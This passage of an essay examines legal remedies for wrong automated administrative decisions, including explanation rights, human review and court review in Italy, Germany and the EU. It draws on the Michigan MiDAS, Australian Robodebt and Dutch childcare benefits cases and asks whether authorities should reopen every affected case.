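The word "actually", which also appears in the passage datenschutz notizen quotes from the judgment, matters for finding errors. The city could answer the applicant by paraphrasing its regulation, under which back pay does not count, but that would describe the rule and not what the program did. "You would have received the subsidy if we had not counted the payment of €2,400" is shorter and lets her find the mistake immediately.

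When a machine-learning model produces the result, many changes to the data might reverse it, and the authority chooses which to mention. If it tells a family that they would have qualified with one more child, the family has nothing to dispute.

If an organisation claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

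This right covers only automated decisions. If an official really assessed the file, the applicant has to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions made by a human, if the authority takes them "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The person affected can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The city's rule-based program is probably not an AI system, in which case Article 86 would not apply.

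It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended text, as marked up by Osborne Clarke (2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The remaining provisions that were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same general date. An applicant could therefore argue that she already has the right. However, the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections and does not cover benefits systems until 2 December 2027, so an authority could reply that until then there is no high-risk system for Article 86 to apply to.

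The dispute may have little practical effect, because the Act's exemption for older systems also covers this duty. For public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest, but an authority that wants people to find its mistakes has no reason to wait until the duty applies.

### A second look by a human

Under rules that France's Constitutional Council approved in 2018, an authority that lawfully automates a first decision still may not use software alone to decide an administrative appeal against it.

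If the city's reviewer only reran the program, it would return €18,900 again, and the applicant would get a second refusal that looked like independent confirmation. Rerunning a learned model is no better, because if the supplier has retrained it since the first decision, the score may well change for reasons unrelated to her complaint.

A useful review starts from the pay slips and the regulation. The reviewer should not be the official who approved the refusal, and should work out the income before looking at the program's figure. Once the reviewer has corrected the income to €16,500, the program can still check the remaining conditions.

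The French rule has the same weakness as the word "solely" in the GDPR, since a reviewer who just signs the program's second answer still complies with the rule's wording. Authorities can reduce the risk of such sign-offs by requiring the reviewer to answer the applicant's objection. They also need to tell people that review is available. After the Robodebt affair, an Australian Royal Commission, a public inquiry, recommended a clear path to review wherever government automates decisions. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes two further recommendations, that departments explain the automation in plain language on their websites and open their business rules to independent experts.

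### Correcting a decision without a lawsuit

The city can also annul its own unlawful measures, a power that Italian lawyers call *autotutela*. Article 21-nonies of Law 241 of 1990 requires a reason of public interest, attention to the interests of the people affected, and action within a reasonable time. If the measure grants permission or an economic benefit, the city must also act within a fixed limit, which Parliament cut from twelve months to six in late 2025.

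The city therefore has six months to annul the 140 wrong grants, except in special cases such as fraud. This limit does not apply to the 60 wrong refusals, so the city can correct those later. The difference seems justified because families have relied on the grants, and nobody has made plans that depend on a refusal.

The authority can usually choose whether to use this power. A citizen can ask it to do so, but Italian courts generally hold that it does not have to reply. Since 2024, however, tax law has required the tax office to correct certain obvious errors, such as a wrong calculation or a mistaken identity, even if the taxpayer never appealed. This duty generally ends a year after the assessment becomes final.

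German social law goes furthest. Under section 44 of the tenth book of the Social Code, an authority that withheld a benefit because it misapplied the law or got the facts wrong must withdraw the decision, even after the time for appeal has passed. It usually pays arrears for up to four years. In Germany, the applicant might therefore get her money even if she had never appealed the refusal.

### What the court examines

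An applicant in Italy normally has 60 days to challenge a measure in the administrative court. The judges can examine the measure, the software behind it, or both.

For a bound decision, reviewing the measure may be enough. The judge needs only the pay slips and the regulation to find that the applicant earned €16,500, and can annul the refusal without seeing the program. This is the quickest way for her to win, but the judgment may never mention the missing clause, in which case the other 59 families gain nothing.

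Some court cases challenge a system rather than an individual decision. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. The claimants, mostly civil society organisations, did not need to show that a particular decision was wrong. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. Such a judgment protects everyone the system could affect, but it does not correct past decisions.

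In an April 2019 judgment concerning teachers, the Italian Council of State held that administrative courts must be able to fully review the algorithmic rule, including whether the automated process is correct in all its parts. A learned model contains no written rule, so judges often have to examine the system itself.

This claim to full review conflicts with an older practice of judicial restraint. When a decision depends on specialist knowledge, such as whether a building has historic value, Italian judges have often asked only whether the authority's assessment is reliable, not whether they agree with it. An authority could try to present everything inside a program as a technical judgment of this kind.

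It makes more sense for a court to review the parts of the program separately. Whether the code follows the regulation is a question of law, and whether the income data are correct is a question of fact, so a court should review both fully. The missing back-pay clause is a legal error even though a programmer made it. But some restraint is reasonable when a court reviews the choice between two respectable methods of forecasting bus passengers. Judges can appoint an expert to help them tell these questions apart, but the expert's fee may exceed a year's rent subsidy.

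Sometimes the authority explains the program for the first time in court. Italian judges tend to reject late reasons for discretionary measures and to be more lenient with bound ones. Leniency disadvantages the applicant even if the late explanation is true, because she had to sue to learn the reasons for the decision. With machine learning, an engineer can also produce a plausible account of a score months later, although no official had it in mind when signing. Logs from the day of the decision are much better evidence than such an account.

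It is harder to decide what should happen when the procedure was defective but the result was right. Procedural defects make an Italian measure open to annulment, not void from the start, and Article 21-octies protects a bound measure from annulment if its content clearly could not have been different. This does not defeat the applicant's claim, since she should have received a grant. But suppose a family that earned €25,000 was correctly refused a grant, and no official had looked at the refusal. If the court annuls the refusal, the city will issue the same one a week later, but upholding it would let the city skip human checks at no risk whenever its program is right.

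When nobody in the city decided a refusal, it would probably be better for the court to require proof from the documents themselves that the refusal was right, and to leave penalties for automating without a legal basis to data protection law. Annulling thousands of correct refusals would help few people. The argument for annulment is still attractive, because Article 21-octies excuses breaches of rules on procedure and form, while non-exclusivity also concerns who exercised the power. On that view, such a refusal has a more serious defect than a missing notice.

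### Michigan's fraud system

All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing a wrong measure and challenging it. When software repeats an error thousands of times, a very large number of wrong measures can go unnoticed or unchallenged.

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud by comparing benefit claims with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the program could find them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

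The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. Together, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Staff involvement doesn't necessarily explain the lower error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of case, and 44% is still a very poor result for a human check.

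Claimants' appeals, legal aid lawyers and a federal lawsuit in 2015 exposed the error. That year, the agency stopped letting the program decide alone, and by 2017 it had reviewed the old cases and refunded about $21 million. Victims also sued for harm such as bankruptcy. Michigan's highest court allowed their claim in July 2022, and the state settled for $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the state had stopped the practice, so the main compensation case seems to be over.

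Few large failures would have been easier to catch. Because 85% of the decisions were wrong, the chance that three chosen at random were all correct was 0.15³, or about 0.3%. An official who picked three files at random and phoned the claimants would almost certainly have found a false accusation in the first week.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what they had declared while receiving benefits. But the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging would give A$1,000 for every fortnight, and the 13 fortnights on benefits would wrongly show undeclared income.

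*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview of the Royal Commission's report, which describes how human checking changed under Robodebt. Compliance officers had previously examined about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay records. Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to create a debt unless the person disproved it, for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told people to keep pay slips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

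From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously checked in a year. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the program could be expected to calculate most debts by averaging. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

Within months, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, explained the fault to the minister in December 2016. Government lawyers had already raised it in 2014, before the scheme began. The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases averaging did not satisfy the tribunal that the debt was accurate, while in 114 the tribunal accepted it. The department did not appeal, and it continued to use averaging for everybody else.

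According to the final figures in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected with these debts.

Redress has come in three stages. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the government announced on 29 May 2020 that it would refund everything people had paid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Soon afterwards, the benefits agency said it would reduce the unpaid ones to zero. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen, some of which suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.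 These documents led to a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

People who had paid money on an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Both groups can instead choose an individual assessment, which may bring much more, such as up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments after individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028. Some victims will by then have waited 13 years. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments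 to be exempt from tax* states that the payments will not count as income that reduces benefits. The government had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily (2026) puts the cost of the scheme at more than A$2.4 billion.

A proper evaluation of the pilot could have caught the error, because comparing even a few dozen averaged debts with real pay slips would have exposed it. But lawyers had already found the legal fault before adoption, and their warning had no effect because the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. Checks can protect people only if someone who receives a bad result is required to stop the procedure.

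### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a machine-learning model scored applications for the risk of errors, and the riskiest went to officials. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the data protection regulator found the use of this indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Other families came under suspicion because investigators targeted their childcare agency.

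Officials checked the files the model picked, but could not see why it had picked them. They also applied a very harsh rule, under which a family that could not prove it had paid its own small share of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. This rule caused most of the financial ruin, while the model only influenced which families faced it.

The courts did not help for years, and the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. By then the National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in a 2017 report, and a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament had pursued the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed the legislature and the judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

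Nearly 70,000 parents applied for redress, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and those with greater losses can claim more. Assessing those claims has been extremely slow, and the government expected to finish in about 2027.

Comparing the flagged group with all applicants could have revealed the nationality bias early. It would not have exposed the problem with the repayment rule, because each demand matched what officials and judges believed the law required. To address that problem, officials needed the power to reduce plainly disproportionate demands and a way to report that the rule was ruining people.

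### Reopening all cases or only those appealed

An authority that discovers a systematic error can correct it only for the people who complained, or look for everyone it affected. There are respectable arguments for limiting correction to those who complained. Deadlines for appeal exist so that decisions eventually become final, and a council cannot plan its budget if old refusals keep being reopened. People who appealed also took on trouble and risk that others avoided.

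These arguments are weak when the authority made the same mistake in every case and can find the cases. Suppose the subsidy is worth €1,800 a year and only six of the 60 families appeal. The city then keeps €97,200 that it owes the other 54 under its own regulation. If the city finds 80 refusals in its logs in which an extra payment pushed the income over the limit, an official can check them in eight hours. The families who did not appeal may have trusted the figure of €18,900, or have had nobody to help them with the letter.

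The Australian figures show that redress reaches far fewer people when they have to come forward. The refunds of 2020 covered every debt based on averaging. The second settlement required people to register, and The New Daily reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which is less than a third of the 433,000 even if all of them qualify. Compensation for distress requires some information from the victim, but the government already knew who had paid money on an unlawful debt and could have sent those people the fixed A$1,750 without a form.

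A government can reopen every case without investigating each one afresh. Because the 2020 refund covered debts based even partly on averaging, the government did not first have to reconstruct what each person had earned in each fortnight. Some people may have kept money they were not entitled to, but that is a minor harm compared with years of delay for the rest. In the Netherlands, by contrast, assessing each family's losses separately has taken longer than the scandal took to come out.

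Wrong decisions in people's favour should be handled differently from wrong refusals. If the city finds that its program granted the subsidy to 140 families who earned too much, it should give them notice and then stop future payments, but it has little reason to demand back money that honest applicants have already spent on rent. A search for wrong refusals should also leave no one worse off, or people will be afraid of it.

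Reopening decisions is hardest when people competed for something in limited supply. If the Italian ministry had rerun the teachers' placements correctly, some teachers would have gained a post near home and others would have lost one they had held for two years. An authority in that position can offer the next vacancies to the people it wronged and compensate them for the wait.

Whichever course it chooses, the authority first has to stop making the error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* describes a later Australian case in which the law on cancelling job seekers' benefits had changed but the software had not. The responsible department paused one type of cancellation in September 2024, after automated decisions had affected 45 people. A single successful appeal could lead to a similar pause if the reviewer had to record the cause of the error and check whether it could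 affect anyone else. Nobody was required to make that check in the 431 Australian tribunal cases that went against averaging.
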